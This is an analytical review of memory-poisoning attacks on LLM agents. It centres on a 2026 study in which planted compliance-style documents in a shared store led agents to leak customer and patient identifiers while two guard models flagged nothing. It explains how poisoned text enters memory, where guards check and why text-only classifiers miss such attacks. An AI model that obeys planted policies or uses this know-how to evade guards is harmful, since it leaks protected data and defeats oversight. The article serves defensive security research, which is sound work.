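# Testing whether guard models detect prompt injection delivered through agent memory, and what a score of zero means

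## How agent memory is poisoned and where guard models check

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, reading files and web pages, calling other software and acting on the results. Many agents also have a memory, which is text they store and can read in later sessions. A session is one run of the agent, from a fresh context to its end. In a memory poisoning attack, an attacker gets text of their choosing into the memory, and that text influences later sessions in which the attacker takes no part.

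Companies try to catch such text with guard models, which are separate classifiers that label an agent's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. It is unclear how much protection they give. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) reported that two guard models flagged none of the documents they had planted in a shared store. They describe one of these guards as trained on memory poisoning. The meaning of such a zero depends on which text the guards received and at what point.

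### What an agent stores, and how it gets there

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which is the context of the current session, from long-term memory, which persists after the session ends. Only long-term memory matters for poisoning. It can hold facts (a user's preferences, a company's policies), records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures, which are lists of steps that the agent loads when a task matches. Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most damaging target because the agent carries them out directly.

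They find four channels through which text enters long-term memory:

1. An explicit instruction. Something in the agent's input tells it to store a piece of information, and the agent stores exactly that.
2. A standing policy in the system prompt, the developer's text that opens every session. The policy typically asks the model to save whatever is relevant or important, and the model judges incoming material against it.
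3. Compaction. When the history of a session grows past some limit, or the session ends, the model condenses it and the agent saves the summary.
4. Turning experience into a procedure. After a new kind of task, or a recovery from an error, the agent writes up the steps as a reusable skill.

The incoming text determines the wording of the memory only through the explicit-instruction channel. Through the other channels, the model chooses what to keep and how to phrase it, so the stored entry may be a paraphrase of what the attacker wrote. Dash and colleagues therefore counted an attack as stored if the memory contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase with the same meaning, and they used a second language model as the judge. For the same reason, a guard that inspects a web page may receive quite different text from a guard that inspects the agent's note about that page.

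Agents also differ in how they read memory back. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so stored entries are present without a search. Company document stores usually retrieve documents by similarity. Software converts each document and the agent's query into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, then adds the few documents nearest the query to the agent's context.

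These design choices make a large difference. Dash and colleagues ran OpenClaw and Hermes on the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, and planted false statements that looked like ordinary facts. The statements reached OpenClaw's memory in 8.33% of tests and Hermes's in 64.50%. Of the stored entries, 5.93% influenced a later session on OpenClaw and 42.12% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one success in 200 attempts for OpenClaw and more than one in four for Hermes. The tests were somewhat artificial, because for email, chat and web browsing the researchers gave the agent the planted text in a labelled block instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool. Still, because both agents used the same model, the wide gap suggests that the rules for writing and reading memory account for much of the risk.

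### From prompt injection to memory poisoning

Memory poisoning grew out of indirect prompt injection, which Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In this attack, text the agent reads while working, and not the user's request, steers what it does. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. In one demonstration, a web page containing instructions invisible to the human reader could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They also pointed out that an attacker could make the effect last by getting the injection copied into memory.

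An ordinary injection has to be put in the agent's context for each attack, whereas a poisoned memory has to be written successfully only once. David Kasabji, a threat-intelligence specialist quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, describes a false fact that the assistant recalls weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. Text that arrived as a stranger's web page or upload also returns as one of the agent's own notes or as a company record. Often nothing marks the difference, because the memory store doesn't record the text's provenance (where it came from and who wrote it). According to Ahad and colleagues, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, three widely used toolkits for building agents, keep no such record by default.

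How easily an attack can be detected also depends on what the planted text looks like. Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if the raw text contains a pattern that a classifier could pick up, such as a command to save something or a claim repeated across a document. A weak-signal attack has no visible command or odd pattern and reads like an ordinary fact, policy or record. Their dataset also has a "moderate" grade. Weak-signal attacks can still be effective. On OpenClaw, fabricated records of past tasks got into memory in 31.67% of tests, compared with 18.25% for plain commands to store something. Dash and colleagues also found that prompt-injection defences caught fewer of the weak-signal attacks.

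### Memory poisoning outside the laboratory

On 10 February Microsoft (2026) published the best evidence so far that people poison assistants' memories in practice. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found businesses using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant text in those memories. Clicking a button opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The report's summary gives over 50 unique prompts from 31 companies across 14 industries, while the body gives 50 examples from the same 31 companies across "more than a dozen" industries.

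These were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminal groups. Microsoft counted attempts, and it reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time. Every prompt also contained an explicit command to remember something, so all of them are on the strong-signal side. The report therefore shows that outsiders try to write to assistants' memories, but not whether anyone does so with text that lacks such a command. Kasabji says in the IT Pro article that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from security researchers.

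Some of those demonstrations involved widely used products. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post from the software-security non-profit OWASP, describes a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. If a developer copied a code repository and approved the installation of its dependencies, an attacker's text could enter the agent's persistent memory, where it affected other projects and survived a reboot. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt.

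The main catalogues of security risks now list the attack. OWASP's top ten for agentic applications, announced on 9 December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), includes it as ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning". The entry covers shared document stores as well as an agent's private notes. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes attackers poisoning stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge or trigger risky behaviour across sessions. The US research organisation MITRE lists the technique as AML.T0080 in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Microsoft's report calls that entry "Memory Poisoning", but its official name is *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, and memory is one of its sub-techniques.

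MITRE created the ATLAS entry on 30 September 2025, more than four months before Microsoft published its findings, so Ahad and colleagues are wrong to write that the findings resulted in the entry. MITRE grades the technique "Demonstrated", a step below the "Realized" it gives some others. A separate entry, AML.T0070, covers malicious or misleading content in the document collections that AI systems search, and is probably the closer match for the next case.

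### One planted policy and three checkpoints

Ahad and colleagues open their paper with an imagined company in which three agents prepare a board report. One pulls customer records from a database, another summarises regulatory trends and the last writes the report. All three search the same document store. The company's real rules forbid customer numbers in board reports. Someone allowed to upload documents adds one that looks like an ordinary compliance policy and requires board reports to list customer numbers.

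Uploading the document puts it into memory without a model having to choose to save it, so none of the four write channels is used. Dash and colleagues exclude stores with several users from their study. The document then passes up to three checkpoints, the points where a guard model can inspect text.

The guard receives the document by itself at ingestion, before storage. The document's only fault is that it contradicts the company's real rule, which the guard does not receive. It contains no command to ignore earlier instructions, no suspicious link and nothing violent or obscene.

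The retrieval checkpoint comes later, perhaps by months. An agent searches the store for reporting requirements, and the results include the planted document among genuine ones. A guard can inspect the document again before the agent reads it. This time the guard may also receive the agent's query and the other retrieved documents, depending on how the company has connected it. Each of the three agents runs its own search, so one reporting cycle can include three such checks.

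At the output stage, which Ahad and colleagues call "composition", the guard receives the finished report, including the customer numbers. The harm is now visible, but lists of customer numbers are normal in many business documents. To detect a violation, the guard would need information about who the readers are and what the company permits them to see.

If all three checks pass, the report goes out. In Ahad and colleagues' system, the agents' outputs also go back into the store, so the next cycle's agents can find earlier outputs that followed the false policy as well as the policy itself. In their imagined company, the compliance team eventually notices the wrong numbers, blames the model and retrains it. The wrong numbers return one reporting cycle later because nobody has removed the false policy document from the store.

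### Guard models, thresholds and error rates

Most current guard models are language models used for a narrow task. According to *DARWIN*, a 2026 paper on attacks and guards, Meta's Llama Guard 3 generates the word "safe" or "unsafe", IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 answers yes or no to a question about harm, and Google's ShieldGemma compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Such models usually cover broad categories of harmful content. A prompt-injection detector is a guard model trained only to recognise injected instructions, and it can be far smaller. PIGuard, one of the defences that Dash and colleagues tested, has 86 million parameters, compared with eight billion for Llama Guard 3.

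Behind the verdict there is normally a number. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a raw score $z$ for every candidate. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a configurable guard system, converts the raw scores of the two possible labels into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The guard flags a text when this probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1. If the raw score for "safe" is one higher than the raw score for "unsafe", $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is about 0.27, so the guard flags the text at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. *PGuard* (2026), a guard for models that handle both text and images, uses separately calibrated thresholds for user queries and model responses, so it can be stricter with one than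 with the other.

A guard that prints the more likely of the two labels in effect uses a threshold of 0.5. It labels a document scoring 0.01 and a document scoring 0.49 both as "safe", so a count of flags cannot distinguish them. Researchers disagree about how well the score can be recovered afterwards. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards for Taiwanese usage, uses the probability of the first output word as the score for models of the Llama Guard type. *OpenGuardrails* argues that in models built to output text labels, the raw scores behind that word are not meaningful for setting a threshold. If that is correct, we cannot tell for some guards whether a missed injection was close to being flagged.

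Two rates summarise how a guard performs at a given threshold. The detection rate (also called recall or the true positive rate) is the share of attacks that it flags. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, defines the false positive rate as the share of safe content that the guard classifies as unsafe. Help Net Security's article *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* provides a small example. It describes an open-source tool that screens every read and write of an agent's memory. The tool applies fixed rules instead of a trained model, but the rates are calculated the same way.

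| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| Harmless items | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The detection rate is 37/40 (92.5%), and the false positive rate is 0/15 (0%). Both rates are needed to judge a guard, because flagging everything would detect every attack and flagging nothing would avoid every false alarm. Even a 1% false positive rate produces 100 false alarms in a store that takes in 10,000 harmless documents, and somebody has to look at each one. *TWGuard* reports from deployment experience that false positives can substantially worsen the user experience and raise maintenance costs, which gives operators a reason to keep thresholds high.

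The zero in the table is also uncertain, because a tool with a true false positive rate of 18% would still flag none of 15 harmless items about one time in twenty. The 92.5% is limited by the choice of attacks. The 40 attack items consisted of prompt injections, tampering with protected entries, leaks of sensitive data and entries of abnormal size. None of these groups covers a false policy written in ordinary business prose, like the one about customer numbers.

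## The 2026 study in which two guard models flagged nothing

The test set Ahad and colleagues published on 12 May 2026 contains only false policies of that kind. They built a working version of their imagined company, planted documents in its shared store and recorded the verdicts of four guard models at every checkpoint.

### The agents and the planted documents

The test system has three agents, connected through the LangGraph toolkit. The first looks up governance policies, the second summarises the obligations in them, and the third writes the report. All three search the same ChromaDB database, and each query returns the three closest documents.

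The database starts with 90 genuine background documents. A planted document has to compete with these to be one of the three that each search returns. The attacker needs no access to the models, their prompts or the users' queries.

Ahad and colleagues tested 70 planted documents, 50 about financial reporting and 20 about health records. Each was written to get an identifier into a report where the rules forbid it. The identifier is a customer or account number in the financial documents and a patient identifier or medical record number in the health documents. The researchers chose the 70 from 117 candidates. A language model drafted 87 of the candidates from public material such as security standards, data-protection law and company filings, and the researchers wrote the other 30. Some of the 70 name the identifier openly and cite a regulation, but ten never name it, so a filter that searches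 for the identifier's name would miss those ten.

The study used five language models in turn as the agents: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. All are small open models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the study has no figures for larger commercial models. The main agent was gpt-oss-20b, which had also drafted the machine-written documents.

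### The four guards

Two of the guards, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, are general-purpose. Llama Guard 3 sorts prompts and responses into categories of harm. (The study gives 13 categories, but the model's documentation page, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, gives 14.) The study lists WildGuard's training scope as adversarial prompts.

The other two guards flagged nothing. AprielGuard-8B, from the software company ServiceNow, is the one the study describes as trained on memory poisoning and attacks against agents. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B is from IBM, and the study lists its scope as harm and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules.

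Elsewhere, though, the paper describes both guards as purpose-built for memory poisoning. That looks wrong for Granite Guardian. IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, the model's documentation page, describes it as a detector for many kinds of risk across business applications, trained on human annotations and on synthetic data informed by IBM's own attack testing. So only AprielGuard has a claim to specialised training, and a score of zero is less surprising for Granite Guardian, a general risk detector.

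### Where the 508 and 510 checks come from

Each document could face five checks by each guard: one at ingestion, three at retrieval and one at output. By the paper's count, though, the search failed to return the planted document ten times, which left the guards nothing to inspect. For each guard that gives

$$70 \times 5 - 10 = 340 \text{ checks.}$$

The search therefore returned the planted document for 200 of 210 queries. Across four guards there were 1,360 verdicts.

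The paper gives two figures for the number of checks added by a separate run over many sessions. The main text gives 168, for a total of 508, which matches the project page of Supreme Lab, the group behind the study. A results table lists 170, which fits the abstract's total of 510. The run covered 56 combinations of a document and an agent model, and three checks for each would make 168, but the paper doesn't show the calculation for either number.

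Even the figure of 340 checks per guard may be slightly too high. An appendix lists 37 of the 70 documents individually, and 13 of those were retrieved for only two of the three queries. That makes at least 13 failed retrievals instead of ten, and therefore at most 337 checks per guard.

None of this affects a count of zero flags. But the 508 checks cover fewer than 508 different attacks, because the guards repeatedly checked the same 70 documents or reports influenced by them.

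### What each guard flagged

The paper reports the share of items that each guard passed at each checkpoint. Converting those percentages back into numbers of flags gives this table for the main run:

| Guard | Ingestion (70 checks) | Retrieval (200 checks) | Output (70 checks) | All (340 checks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 (20%) | 14 (4.1%) |
| WildGuard | 10 (14.3%) | 3 (1.5%) | 21 (30%) | 34 (10%) |
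| AprielGuard-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged nothing at any point, including in the multi-session run. AprielGuard judges separately whether each item is safe and whether it is adversarial, and it returned "safe" and "non-adversarial" every time. The guards did flag ten examples of older memory attacks, so they were not simply failing to run.

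The abstract overstates this result by reporting that four safety classifiers made zero detections. The paper's tables show 48 flags from Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and only the other two guards flagged nothing.

Most of the 48 flags came at the output stage. A company that screened only incoming documents would have had no warning from Llama Guard 3, while WildGuard would have flagged ten documents, or one in seven. It is hard to judge whether those ten flags are real detections, because the paper doesn't report how often WildGuard flags genuine policies.

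WildGuard flagged ten documents at ingestion, but at retrieval it flagged none for the first two agents' queries and three for the last agent's. If it had received the same text each time and always produced the same output for the same text, it should have flagged those ten documents again whenever the search returned them. Either its input changed between the checkpoints or its output varied from run to run. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Its text also reports no WildGuard flags at retrieval, which can't be right, because the overall pass rate of 90.0% is correct only if the three flags are counted, and would be 90.9% without them.

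A larger discrepancy is in the number of documents that got past all four guards, which the paper gives as 54 of 70 (77.1%). WildGuard flagged 30% of the 70 outputs, or 21, so at most 49 documents can have passed all four. The true number could be lower if Llama Guard 3 flagged outputs that WildGuard did not, or if WildGuard flagged other documents at ingestion.

Supreme Lab's page gives a third figure, 92.9%, for the share of documents that evade "all classifiers". In the paper, that is the share (65 of 70) that passed AprielGuard and Granite Guardian and also changed the agents' behaviour. The other five also passed both guards but did not count, because the main agent put the forbidden identifier in its reports just as often without them. The evasion rate against these two guards was therefore 100%, and against all four it was at most 70%.

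The paper appears to have only one public version, so these discrepancies remain. Supreme Lab lists it as under review and promises to release the code and documents on acceptance. Until then, outsiders can't recount the flags from the raw verdicts. The discrepancies don't affect the main finding, though, since every table that covers AprielGuard and Granite Guardian shows zero for both.

### Whether the documents changed the reports

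A guard's silence would matter little if the planted documents had no effect. To measure the effect, Ahad and colleagues ran the agents with and without each document and subtracted one violation rate from the other. They call the result the Causal Drift Gap:

$$\text{CDG} = \text{violation rate with the document} - \text{violation rate without it}$$

The violation rate is the share of the agents' queries that lead to an output containing the forbidden identifier. Suppose none of the three agents includes customer numbers when the store is clean, and two do once the document is there. The gap is then 2/3, or 0.67. If two agents include the numbers either way, the gap is zero. Subtracting the clean-store rate matters because some agents break the rule even without the document, as the five excluded documents showed.

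For the main agent, the mean gap was 0.692 over the 65 documents that had an effect. Of these, 33.8% turned all three agents, which gives the maximum gap of 1, while 40.0% turned two and 26.2% turned one. Counting the five documents with no effect as zeros would lower the mean to about 0.64, which is still large. The ten documents that never name the identifier had a mean gap of 0.50.

The other models were also susceptible:

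| Agent model | Mean gap |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.692 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.614 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.519 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.508 |

The effect appears in models from five developers, so it isn't limited to gpt-oss-20b, which drafted many of the documents and might have been unusually receptive to its own style. That model had the highest score, but the lowest was still above one half. In a small trial with another toolkit, AutoGen, four of five unmodified documents also had an effect.

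The size of the gap depends on what counts as a violation. Searching the output for the identifier's name found violations in 19.5% of cases, and adding a language model as judge raised the figure to 87.7%. A gap of 0.692 is too large to come from the name search alone, so most of it must come from the judge's assessment of the reports.

The main agent's reasoning, which it writes separately from its answer, provides some more direct evidence that the documents were the cause. For 59 of the 65 documents, the agent cited the planted policy in its reasoning as the authority for including the identifier. For the other six, it included the identifier without mentioning the policy. The guards did not receive this reasoning.

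### What happened over twenty sessions

The results so far come from a single session. To test whether the effect lasts, the researchers ran 14 of the more effective documents (those with a gap of at least 0.5) with four agent models, making 56 document-model combinations. They left out Gemma-3-12B because it needed too much graphics memory. They simulated 20 sessions, feeding the outputs back into the store, and measured the violation rate at sessions 0, 5, 10 and 20.

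Their measure here is the Safety Degradation Ratio, which compares the share of outputs without a violation in a later session with the share in session 0:

$$\text{SDR}(T) = \frac{1 - \text{violation rate in session } T}{1 - \text{violation rate in session } 0}$$

If agents broke the rule in 50% of outputs in session 0 and in 90% in session 5, the ratio for session 5 would be 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The actual means were close to that example:

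| Session | Poisoned memory | Clean memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.185 | about 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |

With a planted document in the store, the measure fell to 19.3% of its starting value by session 5 and stayed there. The clean-memory control accumulated old outputs in the same way but had no planted document, and its ratio rose slightly. It could rise because the agents committed some violations in session 0 even without an attack, and fewer later. Accumulated outputs alone therefore don't explain the fall.

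Harmless accumulation did not degrade safety in this study, so it is misleading for Ahad and colleagues to describe the attack as degrading safety 5.6 times beyond what harmless accumulation does. The 5.6 comes from comparing how much of its starting safety each system kept.

The paper's text calls the starting value a baseline, which suggests an unpoisoned system, but both violation rates in the formula come from the poisoned condition. The 19.3% would then measure a further decline after whatever harm the document did in session 0. If every output in session 0 already contained a violation, the formula divides by zero. The paper doesn't explain how such cases were handled, though documents chosen for their strong immediate effect could easily produce them.

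I would put more weight on the simpler figures.

By session 5, the violation rate had reached 100% in 36 of the 56 combinations. At session 20, the gap between poisoned and clean memory averaged 0.702 across 55 combinations; the researchers excluded one outlier with a negative value. The gap was larger for the financial documents (0.833) than for the health records (0.604). Some agents tended to include patient identifiers even with a clean memory, so a planted document could make less difference.

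The paper concludes that defenders have fewer than five sessions before the full effect. The researchers took no measurements between sessions 0 and 5, so they can't determine the timing much more precisely. They named the attack "Semantic Norm Drift", but in 57.1% of the combinations the agents adopted the false rule at once rather than gradually. In the six combinations where the researchers could fit a gradual transition, it took 2.1 sessions on average.

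AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged nothing in this run. The paper gives no multi-session figures for Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, so it is unknown whether they would have kept flagging finished reports as the violations became more frequent.

The lack of alerts can also mislead people who investigate the failure afterwards, which is the problem the paper's title refers to. The researchers took 64 cases of confirmed harm and applied three existing methods for tracing an agent failure to its cause. One method identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases, another gave an ambiguous result in all 64, and the third identified the memory in 32 and the model in 32. Ahad and colleagues attribute the wrong answers partly to the logs, which show a forbidden output, no guard alert, and a policy that looks genuine.

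## The view that text classifiers cannot detect such attacks

Ahad and colleagues call detection from content "structurally impossible", because the planted documents, as text, are legitimate policy. They therefore don't attribute the zero to weaknesses in the two products tested. Dash and colleagues come close to the same view, describing weak-signal attacks as "semantically indistinguishable from legitimate content" and suggesting that the failure of prompt-injection defences is structural. If they are right, any guard that reads only the text should miss these attacks, and better training would not help.

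Neither paper sets the argument out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. The planted text contains no command.
2. The same words could be a genuine policy.
3. The text is harmful only relative to a rule that the guard has not received.
4. Storage removes the record of where the text came from.

The conclusion is that no classifier reading the text alone can separate the attack from a real policy.

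### No command, and a plausible policy

Ahad and colleagues write that their documents, unlike the openly worded injections that Greshake and colleagues studied, contain "no directive instruction at all". The customer-number policy doesn't quite fit that description. It includes an instruction to list customer numbers in board reports, although this is addressed to whoever writes the reports, not to an AI agent in particular.

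One of the paper's defences relies on such instructions. It searches uploaded documents for wording that expresses an obligation near a mention of a data field, and deletes what it finds. In the financial tests this stopped the attack in all 24 cases, which would be hard to explain if the documents contained no instructions. A more accurate premise would be that the text contains only instructions that a genuine policy would also contain.

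The missing command also seems unlikely to explain the zero. The researchers rewrote five of the documents as bare instructions, without the policy language or the citations. WildGuard flagged four of the five, compared with ten of 70 in policy form, so the framing probably matters a great deal for WildGuard. AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each flagged only one and missed the other four, even though all five contained a plain command. The change from zero of 70 to one of five is weak evidence that the rewriting made any difference, because if a guard flagged one of the 75 texts at random, that text would be a bare command about 7% of the time.

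The evidence that the documents could pass as genuine comes from human ratings. Three annotators, who did not know about the security study, rated the machine-drafted candidates from 1 to 5 for plausibility, and the researchers kept those with an average of at least 3.5. The researchers did not put the 30 candidates they wrote themselves through this step. The annotators also rated how concerning each text was, and the researchers kept texts with an average of 2.5 or lower. On the paper's scale, 1 means highly concerning, which would mean the researchers kept the texts that worried the annotators. It is more likely that the paper prints the scale backwards.

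The paper gives no ratings of genuine policies for comparison, so its ratings of these documents support only the claim that people who aren't looking for an attack accept them as policy. That is enough for the customer-number example, since a board that reviews individual accounts might want customer numbers in its reports.

### Harm that depends on a rule

The customer-number policy does harm only because it contradicts the company's real rules. At a company without such rules, the same document might be correct. Dash and colleagues point out that false policies in general look malicious only when compared with what the agent is authorised to store and act on.

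*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases a broader version of this view on Contextual Integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, such as norms about who may receive the information and under what authority. For example, a billing clerk may be allowed to receive customer numbers from a database even though including them in a board report would break a rule.

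The test of this idea used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in only one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that the user's AI assistant was already authorised to act, and in the other it was a neutral request. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a prompt-injection detector, received only the emails. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen email with the claim a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59.

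The two clauses differed in wording, so a classifier trained on such pairs could probably learn to separate them. But it would do so by recognising claims of authority, and it could not tell which claims were false without the user's actual instructions.

Some detectors receive more than the text. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes one that computes an embedding of the user's query together with the whole document, then removes one sentence and computes the embedding again. The difference helps a classifier judge whether the sentence belongs there. The detector consistently beat existing defences at blocking attacks, at keeping the agent useful, or at both. This shows that a limit on text-only guards need not apply to every guard. The attacks were inserted instructions, however, so the result doesn't show that the method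 would catch a false policy.

Some weak-signal attacks do not depend on a company's own rules. One of Dash and colleagues' examples is a false network notice that sends people to an outside website to re-enter their passwords. A guard model could flag that notice as suspicious without any information about the company.

For the customer-number policy, a guard given the company's ban could detect the contradiction. But a genuine rule change would also contradict the ban, so the guard would also need information about whether the person who uploaded the document had the authority to change the rule.

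### How an upload becomes trusted context

That information is usually gone by the time an agent reads the document. Ahad and colleagues call the process the Trust Laundering Chain and divide it into four steps: write, store, retrieve and comply. The origin is lost at the store step, because the database saves the text and its embedding without a label for where they came from. The document then has the same standing as the genuine ones. When a later search returns it, the agent trusts it only because it came from the company's own store.

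Some defences label text by how far the agent should trust it, but the labels may not outlast the session. FIDES, for example, keeps its labels in the running session. Ahad and colleagues tested it on 110 combinations of document and agent model, and in every case the memory store held no label at the start of the next session.

Summaries make the loss worse because they discard the original wording too. Dash and colleagues point out that compaction prompts typically don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect in the small model Qwen2.5-3B. Only 8.3% of attacks succeeded immediately, but summarising turned outside content into a more authoritative form in 99.0% of cases. Filtering by source afterwards failed because the provenance information no longer existed.

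This premise is true of many current systems, but because of how their software works rather than because of the text itself. At ingestion, the system still has the uploader's identity, and an operator could pass it to the guard along with the document.

### Two identical documents

The hardest case for a guard is a pair of documents with exactly the same words. Suppose one company's compliance office decides that board reports should list customer numbers, and uploads a policy to that effect. At another company, which forbids this, an outsider uploads the same text. (The example needs two companies, because in a single store the outsider's copy would only repeat a real rule.)

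A guard that receives only the text must treat the two documents alike. It either misses the attack or blocks the genuine policy. Randomness doesn't help. If the guard flags this text with probability $p$, then over many such pairs

$$\text{detection rate} = \text{false positive rate} = p.$$

More training or a different threshold can change $p$, but cannot make the two rates differ. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a similar result for agents. If an agent observes the same thing in two situations, and an action is appropriate in only one of them, any policy must give the action the same probability in both. They add that whether such a pair exists depends on what the agent can verify.

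The same caution applies to Ahad and colleagues' conclusion, since real attack texts don't have to be identical to genuine policies. For any text-only guard,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate} \le d,$$

where $d$, the total variation distance, measures how much the attack texts as a group differ from the genuine ones. It is 0 if both groups contain the same texts equally often, and 1 if no text could occur in both. The identical pair is the case $d = 0$. Ahad and colleagues never estimated $d$ for their 70 documents. There is some reason to expect more than zero, because the documents had to turn up for several agents' queries, and a compliance office doesn't write with that aim.

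*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) presents a theorem that no deterministic filter reading only the stored text and the query can guarantee a limit on attacks by an adversary who adapts to it. In the proof, the attacker writes fluent text close in meaning to the query and adds a false claim. Sharma shows that the search would return this text but only assumes that the filter would accept it. A filter that rejected everything would be a counterexample, so the theorem needs at least the added condition that the filter accepts genuine text. Even without a worst-case guarantee, a filter could still catch most attacks in practice. Sharma's experiments provide more direct evidence, since fluent text in the style of company policy got past all three simple filters tested, including a keyword list, every time.

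The best experimental support for this view comes from a test using false facts. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted 360 memories with plainly worded errors, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. A screening system that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections blocked none of the 360. The errors cut the agent's accuracy on a standard memory benchmark from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi helps build the screening system, so the result is not promotional.

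A true and a false memory of this kind can differ by a single number, which leaves a classifier almost nothing to learn from. Karunanidhi concludes that telling them apart generally requires information from outside the text. In this benchmark, the memory store held some of that information, because it also contained the genuine record. A guard with access to the store could have detected the contradiction, but not determined which number was right.

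### The reasoning that the output guards did not receive

Ahad and colleagues' system also had evidence outside the text the guards checked. That evidence was the main agent's reasoning, which cited the planted document in 59 of 65 cases. For five of the ten documents that never name an identifier, the agent worked out from the general procedure which identifier to include.

The output guards received only the finished report, and the paper treats this as a reason why guards that check content cannot detect the attack. But an operator could also send the guard the agent's reasoning. Even then, the guard might not recognize the attack, because an agent following a genuine policy would cite that policy in much the same way. In six cases the reasoning never mentioned the document, so the guard would find nothing there.

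The paper also reports that all four guards returned "safe" in the 59 cases, which can't be right if at most 49 documents got past all four.

### What the indistinguishability theorem covers

Ahad and colleagues also present a formal proof about the limits of auditing a model, though it is easy to mistake for a proof that guards must fail. Their theorem compares two systems. One has a sound model and a poisoned memory, and the other has a clean memory and a model that training has made misaligned, meaning that it breaks the rules without being attacked. According to the theorem, any series of session logs from the poisoned system could also have come from the misaligned one, so auditing the model cannot establish which system produced them.

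This claim is about finding the cause of harm after it has happened. The proof assumes that every guard returned "safe", so it cannot explain why they did. Ahad and colleagues nevertheless write that stronger classifiers could not close the gap.

The proof has two problems even as a claim about audits. It replaces the planted document with harmless filler, and the claim is that no field in the log distinguishes the two systems. But the paper defines the log to include the retrieved text, which is a false policy in one system and filler in the other. The proof also requires the filler to keep the planted document's place in the search results, and the reason given is that their embedding vectors have the same length. Vectors of the same length can point in different directions, so the filler could rank differently.

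Besides reading logs, auditors can run the model with a clean memory. A misaligned model would keep breaking the rule, while a sound one mostly would not. Ahad and colleagues made essentially this comparison when they measured the effect of each document. This leaves a narrower claim, that auditors who consider only the outputs, and ignore what the agent retrieved, can blame the wrong cause.

The paper cites the attribution test as evidence for the theorem. In that test, one of three methods attributed the failure to the model in all 64 cases. The methods come from the 2025 benchmark Who&When, where the best accuracy on ordinary failures was 53.5%. The paper gives the probability of the result as $5.21 \times 10^{-22}$. That is $0.465^{64}$, the chance that a method with 53.5% accuracy is wrong 64 times in a row.

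The very low score is limited evidence because memory poisoning was the true cause in every case. A method that always answered "memory" would have scored 100% without being able to tell the causes apart. A proper test would have included some misaligned models. The comparison figure also comes from a different task, which was to find the agent responsible for a failure and the step where it went wrong. Still, the test shows that an investigator who relied only on this method would have retrained the model and left the document in place.

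### What an AI company and a security agency report

The view that input filters miss the more careful attacks has support outside academic papers. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. OpenAI's shorter explainer, *Understanding prompt injections*, defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering.

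In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C advises developers to be wary of filters that block known bad content, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. This objection is different from the claim that the text of attacks carries no signal. He recommends limiting what the system can do if an attack succeeds.

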